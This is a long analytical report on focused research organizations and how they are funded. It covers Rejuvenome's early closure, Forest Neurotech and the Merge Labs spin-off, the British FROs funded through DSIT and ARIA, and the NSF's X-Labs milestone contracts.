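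Rejuvenome planned to test combinations of treatments last, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Rejuvenome Project Seeks to Carry Out Combined Longevity Intervention Studies* (2021). It would first build a table of how each treatment affected different aspects of ageing. Researchers could then look for treatments that complemented each other, such as one that reduced inflammation and another that preserved muscle. They needed to narrow the choice because ten treatments can form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. With 50 mice in each group, testing every pair would take 2,250 mice, and testing every set of three would take another 6,000.

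The project's supporters hoped that some treatments would have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. They pointed out that disabling several genes had made a species of worm live ten times as long, and that three compounds together had lengthened flies' lives more than any one of them alone. The fly result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a combination can work better than each drug alone without exceeding the sum of their effects. For example, three drugs that each add 10% to a fly's life might add only 25% together. Lifespan is also much easier to change in worms than in mice. But the uncertainty was a good reason to do the experiment.

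*$70 Million Rejuvenome Initiative Launches*, an article on the longevity website Lifespan.io, described the project as an FRO. It was unusual for an FRO because its budget was well above Convergent's normal limit of $50 million and two institutions shared the work. Buck housed the mice and laboratories, and Astera handled the data analysis. The announcement named no funder besides Astera, so the project presumably depended on a single donor.

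### How Rejuvenome ended

José Luis Ricón left the technology industry in 2020 to study what was holding back research on ageing, which led to Rejuvenome. In Foresight Institute's *José Luis Ricón*, a short autobiography, he says the project ended in September 2022. In Live Forever Club's *Nicholas Schaum*, Schaum, the project's scientific director, says only that it "ended prematurely". Neither gives a reason, and nobody else involved seems to have published one.

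Rejuvenome cannot have completed much of its plan. It closed 11 months after the Buck Institute's announcement, and the mice in a comparable study normally live for about 30 months, according to de Grey in *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*. Even if the researchers had started with 18-month-old mice on the day of the announcement, the untreated ones would have had about a year left to live. The team may have collected some early measurements, but it does not appear to have released a dataset.

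Many people probably did not notice that the project had stopped. Three months later, Fight Aging! still described combined treatments as part of the project's roadmap. In August 2026, *Astera*, a profile on Lifespan.io, still listed Rejuvenome among the institute's current projects.

An early biography of Marblestone, who was also a consultant to Astera, lists Rejuvenome, E11 Bio and Cultivarium as examples of newly launched FROs. Convergent Research's April 2026 portfolio omits Rejuvenome. That may be fair, since Astera housed the project and Convergent may never have supervised it. But anyone who used the portfolio to estimate how often FROs fail would miss the clearest example of one that closed early.

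The missing explanation matters because the possible causes call for different remedies. If Astera changed its priorities, future founders should look for several donors or ask for more money in advance. If the mice cost more than expected, founders should run a small colony before announcing a large one. If Buck and Astera could not agree on how to run the project, the next FRO should employ everyone itself. The team may also have found a flaw in the design and sensibly stopped. Rejuvenome would have used about $10 million in its first year if it spent at an even rate, leaving $60 million for something better. Go/no-go points exist to allow such decisions, so stopping could even have been a success for the model.

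A short closing report would have been enough to tell these cases apart. It could have stated how much the project spent, what happened to the mice and data, and why the work stopped. Three months of one person's work, at $300,000 per person-year, would have cost $75,000, about a thousandth of the promised budget. But once a project closes, its staff need new jobs and its donors don't much want to discuss a disappointment. Donors should therefore require the report in the original grant agreement and set aside money for it.

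Parts of the idea have continued elsewhere. Schaum now leads operations for a group of British researchers studying ageing in mice, according to Foresight Institute's *Nicholas Schaum*. National Mouse Genetics Network's *The new Ageing Cluster* describes the group's aim as a detailed map of how the animals' molecules, cells and bodies change over time. Aubrey de Grey's LEV Foundation has tested combined treatments on 1,000 mice, starting when they were 18 months old, hoping to make them live a year longer than normal. Rejuvenome would have done both by taking detailed measurements of the same mice that received the combined treatments.

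### Forest Neurotech's scanner

Most brain implants use electrodes, which detect the electrical activity of nearby neurons. Even the most ambitious implants reach only a few millimetres into the brain, and pushing them deeper risks damaging tissue. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres into the brain. A scanner sends in pulses of sound and measures the echoes from moving blood. Busy neurons soon receive more blood, so changes in the echoes show which areas are active.

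This method covers much more of the brain than electrodes do, but with less detail. Sumner Norman, one of Forest's founders, told Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that ultrasound can resolve features about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of brain tissue that size holds dozens of neurons. Blood flow takes a second or more to respond, so the scanner is better at following a mood or a sustained effort than at detecting the rapid signals behind each word of speech. Ultrasound can also change neurons' activity, which might make it useful for treatment.

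Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest to develop research from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), and it launched in October 2023, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. Forest needed a device much smaller than a hospital ultrasound machine, so it used Butterfly Network's chips. Its scanner, Forest 1, is smaller than a key fob. Forest Neurotech's *Ultrasound Technology* describes the scanner as a research tool that can image and stimulate both the surface of the human brain and deep structures.

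Under its five-year agreement with Forest, Butterfly was to receive $20 million for licences, chips, services and the completion of milestones, according to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech*. That is more than Eric Schmidt's entire $14 million gift to Forest. Butterfly also expected income from every device sold, so both sides had commercial sales in mind from the start.

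Less is public about what the scanner has achieved in people. Core Memory reports that Forest has presented results showing that its technology can reach far deeper than other companies' electrodes, and that much of its work concerns mental health. *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in BCI Intel's directory of brain interfaces, mentions a British safety trial of miniaturised ultrasound, but Forest does not appear to have published the results. The scanner's reach is an advantage, but doctors would also need evidence that its images help them diagnose or treat patients.

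### From Forest to Merge Labs

While running Forest, Norman began to think about a start-up to bring the technology to more people. A journalist at Core Memory introduced him to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, around September 2024, less than a year after Forest's launch. Altman and two colleagues from another company, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, were already looking for a new kind of brain interface. They founded Merge Labs with Norman, Aflalo and Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor. The investors included OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video game entrepreneur Gabe Newell.

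BCI Intel calls Merge a spin-off of Forest, but the founders' account suggests a looser connection. Merge also uses ultrasound, but it wants to add proteins that would make neurons' activity easier to detect. Brain cells would probably need gene therapy to make these proteins. Much of Merge's early technology comes from Shapiro's university lab, and some of its developers have joined the company. Forest contributed two founders and their experience of building ultrasound devices for people. It is unclear whether Merge also uses Forest's designs, data or patents.

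It is also unclear who owns them. Caltech may have rights to inventions that Forest's founders made before they left, and Butterfly presumably owns its chip. The rest probably belongs to Forest. The Los Angeles Business Journal describes Forest as a limited liability company, and Convergent reported Biederman as one of its own employees. If Convergent owns that company, it would also control Forest's inventions and have to negotiate any licence with Merge.

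Forest has not closed. Convergent's portfolio still included it in April 2026, after Merge's launch, and Forest still presents itself as a non-profit. Convergent Research's *Get involved* promises that academics and non-profits will keep free use of an FRO's intellectual property for research, whatever commercial arrangements follow. That promise gives researchers nearly everything they need when the product is software. A university that wants a scanner can use Forest's inventions without paying for a licence, but it still needs somebody to supply the chip, build the device and repair it. The promise also does not obviously cover improvements that Merge makes later.

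### Where an FRO's work can go

The table compares the four possible transitions and gives an example of each. Two of the examples are only plans or possibilities.

| Route | When it makes sense | Main risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting non-profit | Many people rely on a tool that needs constant maintenance | It has to raise money every year | The planned Lean Foundation |
| Public body or public project | A government programme needs the tool | Budgets and priorities change | A national brain-mapping project could adopt E11's methods |
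| Company | The product needs factories, clinical trials or a sales team | Researchers lose access or cannot afford it | Merge Labs, to the extent that it builds on Forest |
| Closure | The idea fails or somebody else solves the problem | Data and lessons disappear | Rejuvenome |

An FRO can also combine routes, much as [C]Worthy shared its work with CarbonPlan. Forest could let a company develop a medical product while a university or non-profit kept supplying scanners to researchers.

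Marblestone and Gamick do not expect an FRO to bring its technology into general use before its money runs out. They want it to at least point to a new way of doing experiments or creating technology, and they count only a change across a whole field as "true success". By the first standard, an FRO can be worthwhile even if someone else has to bring the technology into general use. The American research agencies for energy and health employ specialists who help projects find others to continue their work, and Convergent is setting up something similar.

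### Did charity pay for a private company?

Forest's donors paid $14 million for a team to develop a scanner and learn how to use it in people. Investors would have taken a share of the company in return for the same money, perhaps a fifth or more. Donors normally take no share, so when the founders later start a company in the same field, they and their new investors can keep what the early investors would have owned. Critics can reasonably call this a charitable subsidy for private gain, even if everyone involved wanted to help patients.

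The best defence is that Forest's technology will help few people if it stays in a small non-profit. A new brain implant needs years of clinical trials, regulatory approval and a reliable factory. Merge's $252 million is about 60% as much as Convergent had raised for all its FROs by August 2026, and Merge may need much more. Convergent Research notes that venture capitalists have far more money than philanthropists who fund science.

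The donors funded only some of the risky years, and Merge's investors are taking a large risk too. No existing gene therapy could spread the proteins widely enough through the brain, according to Core Memory, and Blania expects the work to take many years.

But this defence raises the question of why Forest needed charity. Convergent tells applicants that an idea should be a start-up if a start-up could pursue it without seriously changing its mission, and it lists "Do my startup idea, just with nonprofit funding" among the common mistakes in proposals. Investors have now put a large sum into an even more speculative version of ultrasound. They might not have done so in 2023, before Forest had done its work and Altman had taken an interest. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* explains the company's investment partly by the hope that brain interfaces will give people a natural way to use AI,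 which has little to do with providing a scanner for neuroscientists.

The case for funding Forest with charitable money therefore depends mostly on what it gives researchers outside Merge. If dozens of labs use Forest 1 and publish what they learn, donors paid for a public good that a start-up might not have provided. If the main result is instead a better-prepared team for Merge, they mostly helped a company that could have found other money. The number of independent labs that have the scanner would help show which happened, but Forest does not seem to publish it.

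The prospect of starting a company can also affect an FRO before anyone leaves. A founder who hopes to raise venture capital has reasons to delay publishing a useful method, patent more of the work and choose experiments that will impress investors. Nothing public suggests that Forest's founders did this. But Norman met Altman early in Forest's life, and donors would want to know when the discussions became serious and who on Forest's board was protecting the non-profit's interests. Convergent also has a possible conflict of interest, because its donors now include the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI is an investor in Merge.

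### What a licence or shares could settle

Convergent is a tax-exempt charity, and American law does not allow such a charity to transfer its property to insiders for less than it is worth. The law protects patents and equipment better than knowledge, so a charity can set conditions on the use of its inventions but cannot fully control what former staff do with their experience. Norman and Aflalo can take what they learned at Forest to a new job, and California generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Convergent itself tells prospective staff that they may become the leading experts in an industry their FRO creates.

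The most important term of the licence is its exclusivity. Investors may refuse to pay for clinical trials if a rival can copy the device as soon as it works, so a company has good reason to ask for exclusive rights. But the charity could limit those rights to brain interfaces for patients and consumers, and let others use the same inventions in surgery or basic research. The licence could also let the charity take the rights back if the company stopped developing the technology. Otherwise, the company could keep others from using an invention it no longer wanted.

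A hardware licence should also cover supply. Convergent's promise of free research use would be worth more if a company that licensed the scanner had to sell it to academic labs at cost for, say, ten years. This would burden a young company, but research scanners would be a small part of its production if the medical product succeeded.

The charity could ask for royalties, shares or both. Royalties give it a percentage of sales, but only if the company sells something that uses the licensed inventions. This is a serious weakness in a case like Merge's, where the final product may be very different from Forest 1. Shares keep their value even if the company replaces the original technology. Suppose a charity receives 4% of a new company, later investors reduce this to 2%, and the company is eventually worth $5 billion. The charity's shares would be worth $100 million, enough to start two to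 five more FROs.

Shares would also give the charity a financial reason to favour the company. The charity might agree to broader exclusive rights than the public interest justifies, or choose future FROs for their commercial prospects. It could reduce these risks by letting an independent trustee manage the shares and by not letting anyone who might profit take part in decisions about licences.

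Donors should settle these terms before an FRO starts, when nobody knows which inventions will be valuable or which founders will leave. Convergent already requires founders to include technology transfer plans in their proposals. If it published those plans, along with any later licences and shareholdings, outsiders could check whether Forest's donors had kept anything for the public when Merge began.

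## Bind Research, Meridial and Echo Labs: FROs with British public money

Private donors chose most of the FROs described so far and seldom published their terms. In Britain, two public bodies have held open competitions that led to three more: Bind Research in 2025, and Meridial and Echo Labs in 2026. Bind won its money from a government scheme, the Research Ventures Catalyst, and had to raise the same amount from other sources. Meridial and Echo Labs came out of a training programme that Convergent ran for ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. It is too early to judge their results, but all three have said what they intend to build.

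### The Research Ventures Catalyst

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) opened the Research Ventures Catalyst in July 2023 with £50 million. DSIT's *Research Ventures Catalyst Stage 1 application guidance* (2023) allowed a venture in any discipline to ask for up to £25 million over at most eight years. The venture had to make its government-funded results public and could not expect more government money afterwards. DSIT's Q&A, *Research Ventures Catalyst* (2023), adds that the matching money had to be cash, so a university could not offer the use of its laboratories instead.

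Assessors marked written applications out of 20, with ten marks for the proposed organisation, five for the team and five for the research. An applicant with adequate science (3 marks) could beat one with outstanding science (5 marks) by making a better case for a new kind of institution. This weighting makes sense for a scheme meant to test institutions, and it made applicants explain why a university or company could not do the work. But it could also reward a clever organisational design for ordinary research, though the top scorers also had to defend their proposals before a panel.

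DSIT gave 12 shortlisted teams up to £100,000 each to spend six months on detailed plans. Four proposed FROs, according to DSIT's *Research Ventures Catalyst* (2024). DSIT's *Research Ventures Catalyst* (2025) lists the three winners: PharosAI (£18.9 million), which is building a platform for cancer data; Bind (£12.9 million); and MEMetic (£6.1 million), which makes membranes for cleaning water. MEMetic had also proposed an FRO, but DSIT now uses the term only for Bind.

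The winners raised £44.7 million to go with £37.9 million of public money, though some of the donors might have given anyway. According to Help to Grow's *Game-changing fund opens in UK to boost science and tech research*, the government was already talking to Schmidt Futures about up to $20 million of support when the scheme opened. Eric Schmidt became one of Bind's donors. A matching rule also gives donors a veto. Rodriques hoped that government competitions would make funding depend less on personal contacts, but a Catalyst team with top marks and no donor would have received nothing beyond its planning grant. DSIT tried to reduce this problem by offering to show proposals to possible investors.

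### Bind Research

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Disordered proteins keep changing shape, so they have no lasting pocket. Some are involved in cancer and Alzheimer's disease. In March 2026, Karunanithy, Löhr and colleagues wrote in *Making disordered proteins druggable* that there were still no approved small-molecule drugs aimed specifically at these proteins.

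Bind Research (2025) said at its launch that more than 30% of human proteins are disordered. Karunanithy and colleagues instead wrote that more than 30% of the amino acids in human proteins are in disordered regions. The second figure includes the floppy parts of proteins that otherwise hold their shape.

In a prospectus, *A new venture to exploit disordered proteins as drug targets*, Bind's founders planned first to build a system that combined laboratory tests, simulation and AI to examine many proteins and molecules at once. They would then use it on millions of protein-molecule pairs (100 proteins and 10,000 molecules make a million) and publish the data. Finally, they would train an AI system to suggest promising molecules for any disordered protein from its sequence alone. They argued that university pay scales make it hard to hire top engineers, and that drug companies would keep the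 most useful findings to themselves.

Fast screening is mostly an engineering problem, which suits an FRO. But Bind is also betting that binding to disordered proteins follows general rules that an AI system can learn, and its founders admit that the mechanisms are still poorly understood. A molecule might also bind to a protein without changing the protein's function. Together, these uncertainties pose more scientific risk than Kalil's test for an FRO would ideally allow. The data would still be useful if the AI failed, because other researchers could avoid repeating tests that found nothing.

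The best test of the AI would use proteins that Bind had left out of the training data. Suppose one in 1,000 molecules chosen at random binds to such a protein, but 20 in 1,000 chosen by the AI do. Drug developers would then need a twentieth as many tests to find each molecule that binds.

Gabi Heller is Bind's chief executive and chief scientific officer. Thomas Löhr leads computing, and Gogulan Karunanithy leads magnetic resonance, a way of studying how molecules move and interact. Bind has laboratories in London. Nineteen of its staff signed the March white paper, which described a platform still in development.

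The founders wanted up to £30 million for a seven-year project. They raised £25.8 million, half from DSIT and half from Schmidt, the instrument maker NanoTemper, the Chordoma Foundation (a charity for a rare bone cancer) and the Klaff Family Foundation. In an early 2025 job advert, *(Senior) Computational Scientist, Machine Learning*, Bind Research promised applicants more than four and a half years of guaranteed funding. Unless Bind has shortened its plan, it may have to raise more money for the last two years.

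DSIT required finalists to submit a table of milestones, as specific and numerical as possible, and a plan for the end of the term. Neither DSIT nor Bind appears to have published Bind's milestones or plan, though the prospectus mentions new non-profits and start-ups as possible successors. Bind intends to share its tools, software and data but protect its rights to particular drug molecules. Few companies would pay for clinical trials of a drug that anyone could copy. Patents can be compatible with the Catalyst's rule on public results, because a patent reveals an invention while limiting who can sell it.

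### ARIA's founder residency

ARIA's programme directors choose "opportunity spaces", neglected areas of research where they think a breakthrough is possible, and fund teams to work in them. In October 2024 ARIA announced nine Activation Partners, organisations that would help turn this research into products, companies and institutions. It had received almost 200 applications (Shah, *One year of Activation Partners*, 2026). Convergent Research was one of the nine, and the stated goal of the collaboration was at least one British FRO (Convergent Research, *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner*, 2025).

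Convergent and ARIA chose the teams in stages:

- **Early 2025:** Convergent's open call drew more than 90 proposals within weeks. A full application was five pages long.
- **April and May:** Convergent planned hour-long online interviews with selected applicants, followed by a day in Britain for the finalists. Convergent Research's *Call for UK FRO Proposals* describes that day as a mixture of workshops, interviews with both organisations and five-minute pitches.
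- **June to December:** Five teams spent six months developing their plans.
- **December:** The teams presented their proposals at a pitch day at the National Theatre in London.
- **February 2026:** ARIA said it had chosen two teams for anchor funding, a first large grant around which an organisation can raise more.

Convergent Research's *Call for Focused Research Organizations (FROs) in the UK* offered each participant £20,000 for the six months. Founders could keep their jobs if they could spare 20 hours a week. Participants attended training, interviewed future users, ran a workshop with others in their field and wrote a technical and operational plan. Besides the two winning ideas, the teams worked on heat-resistant algae for coral reefs, software for environmental data and hardware for trustworthy AI, according to ARIA's *Innovator Circles, FROs, and a look into biological computation*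 and Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium*.

About one proposal in 18 led to a place in the residency, and two of the five teams then won funding. If each team had two paid founders, the stipends came to £200,000, about 1% of the £21 million that ARIA later awarded. Convergent's staff were an additional cost. Even so, the residency is a cheap way to discover a bad plan before anyone has hired 20 people. Convergent had told applicants to expect one or two winners, but neither it nor ARIA seems to have explained why these two teams beat the other three.

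### Meridial

Meridial received £14 million to build a microscope system that can map synapses in living animals and follow them over time. E11 Bio and the electron microscope projects map tissue taken from dead animals, so each of their maps shows a single moment. With Meridial's system, researchers could map the same animal's synapses before and after it learned something, fell ill or received a drug. That would especially help drug developers, who would no longer have to compare the brains of different animals, which vary even without a drug.

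Mehmet Fisek founded Meridial, a London-based organization, and is its chief executive. Convergent Research's *Meridial* lists ARIA as the organization's only supporter. After its launch in April 2026, Meridial planned to spend the year expanding its team.

ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) says Meridial will build and run systems that track synapses in local and long-range circuits over extended periods. This clearly describes the product but sets a loose target, which Meridial could meet by following a few hundred synapses for a fortnight or millions for a year. A firmer target would specify the number of synapses, the time between images and an acceptable error rate. Meridial could measure its errors by examining some of the same tissue with an electron microscope afterwards.

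### Echo Labs

Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. Ecologists collect plenty of data, but different groups record different things in different places, often only once. Echo wants to combine satellite images, sound recordings, traces of DNA and field surveys in a model it can keep up to date. If the model worked, a government might learn that a wetland was deteriorating while there was still time to protect it.

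Kaja Wasik, the chief executive, founded Echo Labs with Molly Blank, who leads technology, and Tosca Tindall, who leads product development. Echo Labs also lists Ștefan Istrate, who works on machine learning. It invites donors to help speed up the project.

The most detailed public goals are in Convergent Research's *Echo Labs*, an advert for a chief science officer at £100,000–130,000 a year. Within six months, the new officer was to:

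- define "ecosystem condition" and decide what Echo would not measure;
- review existing data to guide early go/no-go decisions about collecting more;
- choose a few useful tasks for the first models;
- produce a first sampling design and a list of scientific risks.

These are one employee's targets rather than Echo's agreement with ARIA, but they are sensible. Checking old data before paying for new fieldwork could save a good deal of a £7 million budget. The first item is more worrying, because Echo has to decide what to measure before it can build the tool. E11 and PTI started with quantities their fields already understood.

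Forecasts will also be hard to test before the FRO ends. A four-year FRO can check its forecasts against only four springs, and some ecosystems take decades to change. Echo could instead test its model on old records, for example by giving it data up to 2015 and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. The model would need to be more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming that each site stays as it is.

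### How far the awards go

The table converts the sums at $1.30 to the pound and uses the earlier figure of $300,000 for a person-year.

| FRO | Public award | Other money | Total in dollars | Term | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind Research | £12.9 million | £12.9 million | $34 million | Seven years planned; over four and a half guaranteed in early 2025 | 110 |
| Meridial | £14 million | None announced | $18 million | Not announced; the call suggested three to five years | 60 |
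| Echo Labs | £7 million | None announced; seeking donors | $9 million | Not announced; the call suggested three to five years | 30 |

Bind's funding is well within Convergent's usual range of $20–50 million. Meridial's is just below that range, and Echo's is less than half the minimum. Echo's award is also below the £10–14 million that Convergent told applicants to plan for. The award would pay for six people for five years, or ten for three. Lower British salaries should make the money go further, since the top salary in Echo's advert is about half what the chief executives of EvE Bio and Cultivarium earned in 2024.

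Convergent Research called both ARIA awards "initial" when it announced them, but neither FRO has published its full budget. Suppose Echo's plan costs £12 million over five years. If Echo spent at a steady rate, £7 million would last 35 months. If a new donor took nine months to decide, Echo would have to apply by month 26, probably before there was much evidence of how accurate its forecasts were. It could also scale back its plan, perhaps by covering one type of habitat instead of several.

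The Catalyst made ventures find their matching money before they received the main grant, which reduced the risk that they would have to search for it halfway through. For new FROs, ARIA could pay for a first stage on its own and help teams secure pledges for the rest, to be paid if they pass a go/no-go point.

### What public funding changed

Anyone who met the entry rules could apply to either scheme, and the Catalyst also published its marking system. Neither scheme produced FROs quickly. Bind launched more than 18 months after the Catalyst opened, and the two ARIA-funded FROs launched nearly 15 months after Convergent's webinar for applicants.

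ARIA also limited its competition to proposals that fit an opportunity space. Programme directors choose these spaces and help to evaluate the teams, which gives them much of the influence over which fields get money that donors have in American FROs. Mary Wang of Convergent told Shah that the directors' involvement helped to persuade leading scientists that Britain was the best place to build an FRO. It may also bring the new tools their first users, since Jacques Carolan, the director whose space includes Meridial, already runs programmes on brain technology.

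Directors can also change their minds. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) says the agency expands, alters or stops work as evidence comes in, and it changed course on parts of its Safeguarded AI programme that year. Meridial and Echo could therefore get more money after a good result or none after a bad one. Public, dated milestones would help outsiders tell whether a decision was scientific or reflected a change in a director's preferences.

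Shah, who runs the Activation Partners scheme, reports that it received far more FRO proposals than expected. An offer of £10–14 million would attract applicants to almost any model, so this is better evidence of unmet demand for large grants than of a particular need for FROs. ARIA's other main lesson was that each partner wanted arrangements suited to how it worked, so ARIA adapted its processes. In April 2026 it opened a second call for partners, focused on AI in science.

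Both schemes also tied the work to Britain. Convergent's founders had to launch their FROs there by the second quarter of 2026, and Catalyst applicants had to intend to exploit their results in or from the country. Such a condition is natural for taxpayers' money but unusual for a public good, since a laboratory in Boston will be able to download Bind's data as easily as one in London. Britain's advantage will have to come from the skilled staff, local collaborations and companies that develop around the three FROs.

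## The National Science Foundation's X-Labs: the model at federal scale

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities, plans to spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research teams called X-Labs. That is more than 30 times the public money awarded to the three British FROs. Like FROs, X-Labs have full-time staff, a single mission and set points at which the work either continues or stops. But NSF pays them mainly as they reach milestones, and it wants technologies that private investors will eventually take over. It announced the first seven teams in December 2026, after months of argument over whether the money was coming out of ordinary research grants.

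### Watney's four kinds of award

The name comes from Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank IFP, who proposed in an August 2025 essay that federal agencies fund 25 independent research organisations, each with $10–50 million a year for seven years. Most federal science money goes to individual investigators for projects they have described in advance. Watney argued that using AI in science takes engineers, computing and large datasets that such grants rarely cover. Two of the essay's examples were developed outside this grant system. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the philanthropically funded Arc Institute made Evo 2, which analyses genomes.

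Watney wanted the money to arrive as block grants, which an institution can spend on a broad purpose instead of a single specified project. There would be four types of award:

| Award | What it would pay for | What the funder would bet on |
|---|---|---|
| X01 (Excellence) | Institutes for open-ended basic science, like Janelia or the Arc Institute | The people |
| X02 (Execution) | Time-limited teams that build a missing dataset, tool or platform | The problem |
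| X03 (Experimentation) | Organisations that find and fund early ideas, like Convergent Research | The judgement of those choosing |
| X04 (Exploration) | Planning and early tests for a new institution, at $1–3 million over two years | A proof of concept |

An X02 lab is effectively an FRO, and Watney cites FROs as the model. But even the smallest X02 award would total $70 million over seven years, well above Convergent's usual range.

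No more than 70% of the labs could renew for a second term. With 25 labs, at least eight would have to leave after seven years, however well they had done. The cap would make room for new labs, but it might also close a good basic science institute to meet a quota. It would matter less for X02 labs, which are supposed to finish anyway.

Together, the 25 labs would cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year. A related proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, asked for 20 labs, with the money to come from the existing budgets of NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy.

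### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended long-term federal agreements with FROs and similar organisations. In December, NSF asked the public to comment on a scheme then called Tech Labs. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reported that NSF expected to choose about three topics, fund two to four teams in each for nine months, and then keep funding one or two per topic. Those teams would get $10–50 million a year for at least four years.

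NSF launched the scheme as X-Labs on 14 May 2026, according to R&D World. It kept Watney's upper limit of $50 million a year but changed much of the rest. A short planning phase serves the purpose of X04, and the full awards are closest to X02. The scheme has no equivalent of the open-ended institutes of X01 or the regranting organisations of X03. Watney told Zhang in December that it would be good to see such funding applied to more "blue sky" research, which the final scheme does not do.

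The budget is also far smaller than Watney's. Over six years, $1.5 billion would pay for five labs at $50 million a year each, or 25 at $10 million. Mervis (2026), in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, reported that NSF planned perhaps half a dozen labs with as much as $300 million each. Six labs at that maximum would cost $1.8 billion, so some would have to get less.

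Applicants must fit one of NSF's topics. NSF opened two in May and announced three more in September:

- scientific instruments for sensing and imaging;
- quantum systems, in particular the components that connect them;
- AI for physical systems, which NSF has since renamed "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems";
- "From Sequence to Function", which the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative* describes as designing proteins or whole genomes that behave predictably;
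- "Computation at the Limit of Physics".

A team with an excellent plan for mapping ocean chemistry cannot submit it to X-Labs because it falls outside NSF's chosen topics. NSF did ask for suggestions of further topics in September. ARIA's programme directors in Britain also limit the topics that teams can propose.

### Contracts that pay for milestones

NSF funds X-Labs through Other Transaction contracts, which are neither grants nor ordinary government purchases. They free NSF and the team from many of the standard rules on both, so the two sides can negotiate terms to suit the project. That doesn't mean the terms are loose. The solicitation, in which NSF sets out the rules for applicants, describes a sequence of phases with a decision before each full-scale award:

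- **Phase 0** lasts 9 to 12 months and pays up to $1.5 million. The team refines its plan and prepares to run an independent lab.
- **Phase 1** lasts two to three years and pays up to $50 million a year. Only Phase 0 teams can compete for it.
- **Phase 2** has no fixed length. NSF will fund it for teams that did well in Phase 1, and may add a Phase 3 if it thinks that is in the national interest.

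At $300,000 per person-year, a Phase 0 award would pay for six or seven people for nine months. A Phase 1 lab with the maximum funding could employ more than 160 people, several times as many as a typical FRO. NSF asks each Phase 0 team for small, medium and large budgets and an explanation of what each would achieve. Philanthropists could benefit from doing the same, because a donor who sees only one budget learns little about what the last $10 million would achieve.

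In Phase 1, NSF pays each lab regular sums for quarterly reports and meetings, but says these will not cover the full cost of a large lab. Labs should earn substantially more by reaching progress milestones with measurable results. NSF pays a milestone invoice only after it has accepted the evidence that the milestone is complete.

This could leave a young lab short of cash. Suppose it has a Phase 1 contract for $40 million over two years and spends $5 million a quarter. It receives 25% of the contract, $10 million, in eight equal quarterly payments for reports. If the lab reaches its first progress milestone after nine months, it will have spent $15 million and received $3.75 million by then. It will need $11.25 million from other sources, and more if the milestone is late.

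A university or a large company could lend the lab that much, but a new non-profit probably could not. Even Convergent had little unrestricted money to spare at the end of 2023. NSF and the team could agree on small early milestones, and NSF expects in its solicitation that labs will grow as they earn payments. But an instrument that needs all its specialists from the start is hard to build with a team hired in stages. Philanthropists might do more good by lending to X-Labs against future payments than by adding to their budgets, since a modest fund could help several labs in turn.

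### Measurable goals return

NSF has brought back the measurable, preset milestones that Convergent gave up, and has tied most of the money to them. Teams can renegotiate the milestones when the technology changes, and a lab can miss several and still win Phase 2. NSF says even effective teams may miss some risky targets.

But it would still lose the payments. A team might have to choose between a milestone it has a 90% chance of reaching and a more valuable one with a 40% chance. If both pay $5 million, the safe milestone is worth $4.5 million on average and the risky one $2 million. The team will propose the safe one unless NSF pays more than twice as much for the other. NSF could also pay for a well-run test that gives a negative answer. A team that proves in six months that its approach cannot work has saved the government a lot of money, but a contract that pays only for success would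 penalise it.

NSF staff have a good deal of discretion in selecting teams. Teams first submit eight pages, and NSF invites some of them to present their plans online. Outside experts and federal employees comment individually, and NSF staff then rank the teams. The team and its structure count about as much as the mission. This process resembles the 2020 memo's idea of letting one manager back a project that a committee would reject, though several officials share the decision.

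Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs and previously worked at DARPA, traces the scheme to early discussions of FROs. He told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that the attraction is a chance to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects". That sounds more like Watney's X01 than an FRO, which starts with what the team will build. NSF asks for both a team and a project in its solicitation, and rules out proposals that would advance several lines of research without a defined mission.

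### The first seven teams

On 7 December 2026 NSF announced that it intended to make Phase 0 awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments. Their fields include microscopy, neuroscience, biosensing, bioengineering and photonics. At $1.5 million each, the awards would cost at most $10.5 million.

One of the seven is Theia Labs, from Convergent Research. It aims to map all the proteins in a piece of tissue, and the sugars that cells attach to them, one molecule at a time and without removing them. PTI measures large numbers of proteins cheaply, but it has to extract them first, so its results don't show where in the tissue each one was. Theia's map would show which molecules are next to each other. This matters in a tumour, for example, where cancer cells and immune cells mix.

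Another is the Living Intelligence Observatory at MIT, which is working with the hospital group Mass General Brigham. It plans to develop microscopes that use AI to work out a cell's state from light alone, including which genes are active, which proteins it contains and how it is using energy. Biologists usually have to destroy a cell to measure these things. With light alone, they could measure the same cell again the next day. The main risk is that an AI system trained on one kind of cell will make convincing but wrong guesses about another, so the team would need to check its guesses by destroying some of the cells after imaging and measuring them directly.

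NSF has not yet committed to building either machine. If it keeps to its plan of one or two full awards per topic, at least five of the seven teams will stop or look for money elsewhere. EverGlade's *NSF X-Labs Topic 2 Seeks Breakthrough Scientific Instrumentation for Sensing and Imaging* gave August 2027 as the expected start of Phase 1, based on a November start for Phase 0, so that date may well slip.

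### Independence from universities, and from Convergent

A scheme for research outside traditional institutions has given one of its first places to MIT. The rules allow this because a university, company or other organisation can host a team during Phase 0. By Phase 1 the team has to pass what NSF calls an autonomy test, with six conditions. The lab must:

- make research and organisational decisions in days instead of weeks;
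- decide how to spend its money without a parent institution's approval;
- control its research direction and partnerships;
- own and license its inventions;
- hire people and set their pay;
- have no board in common with a parent institution.

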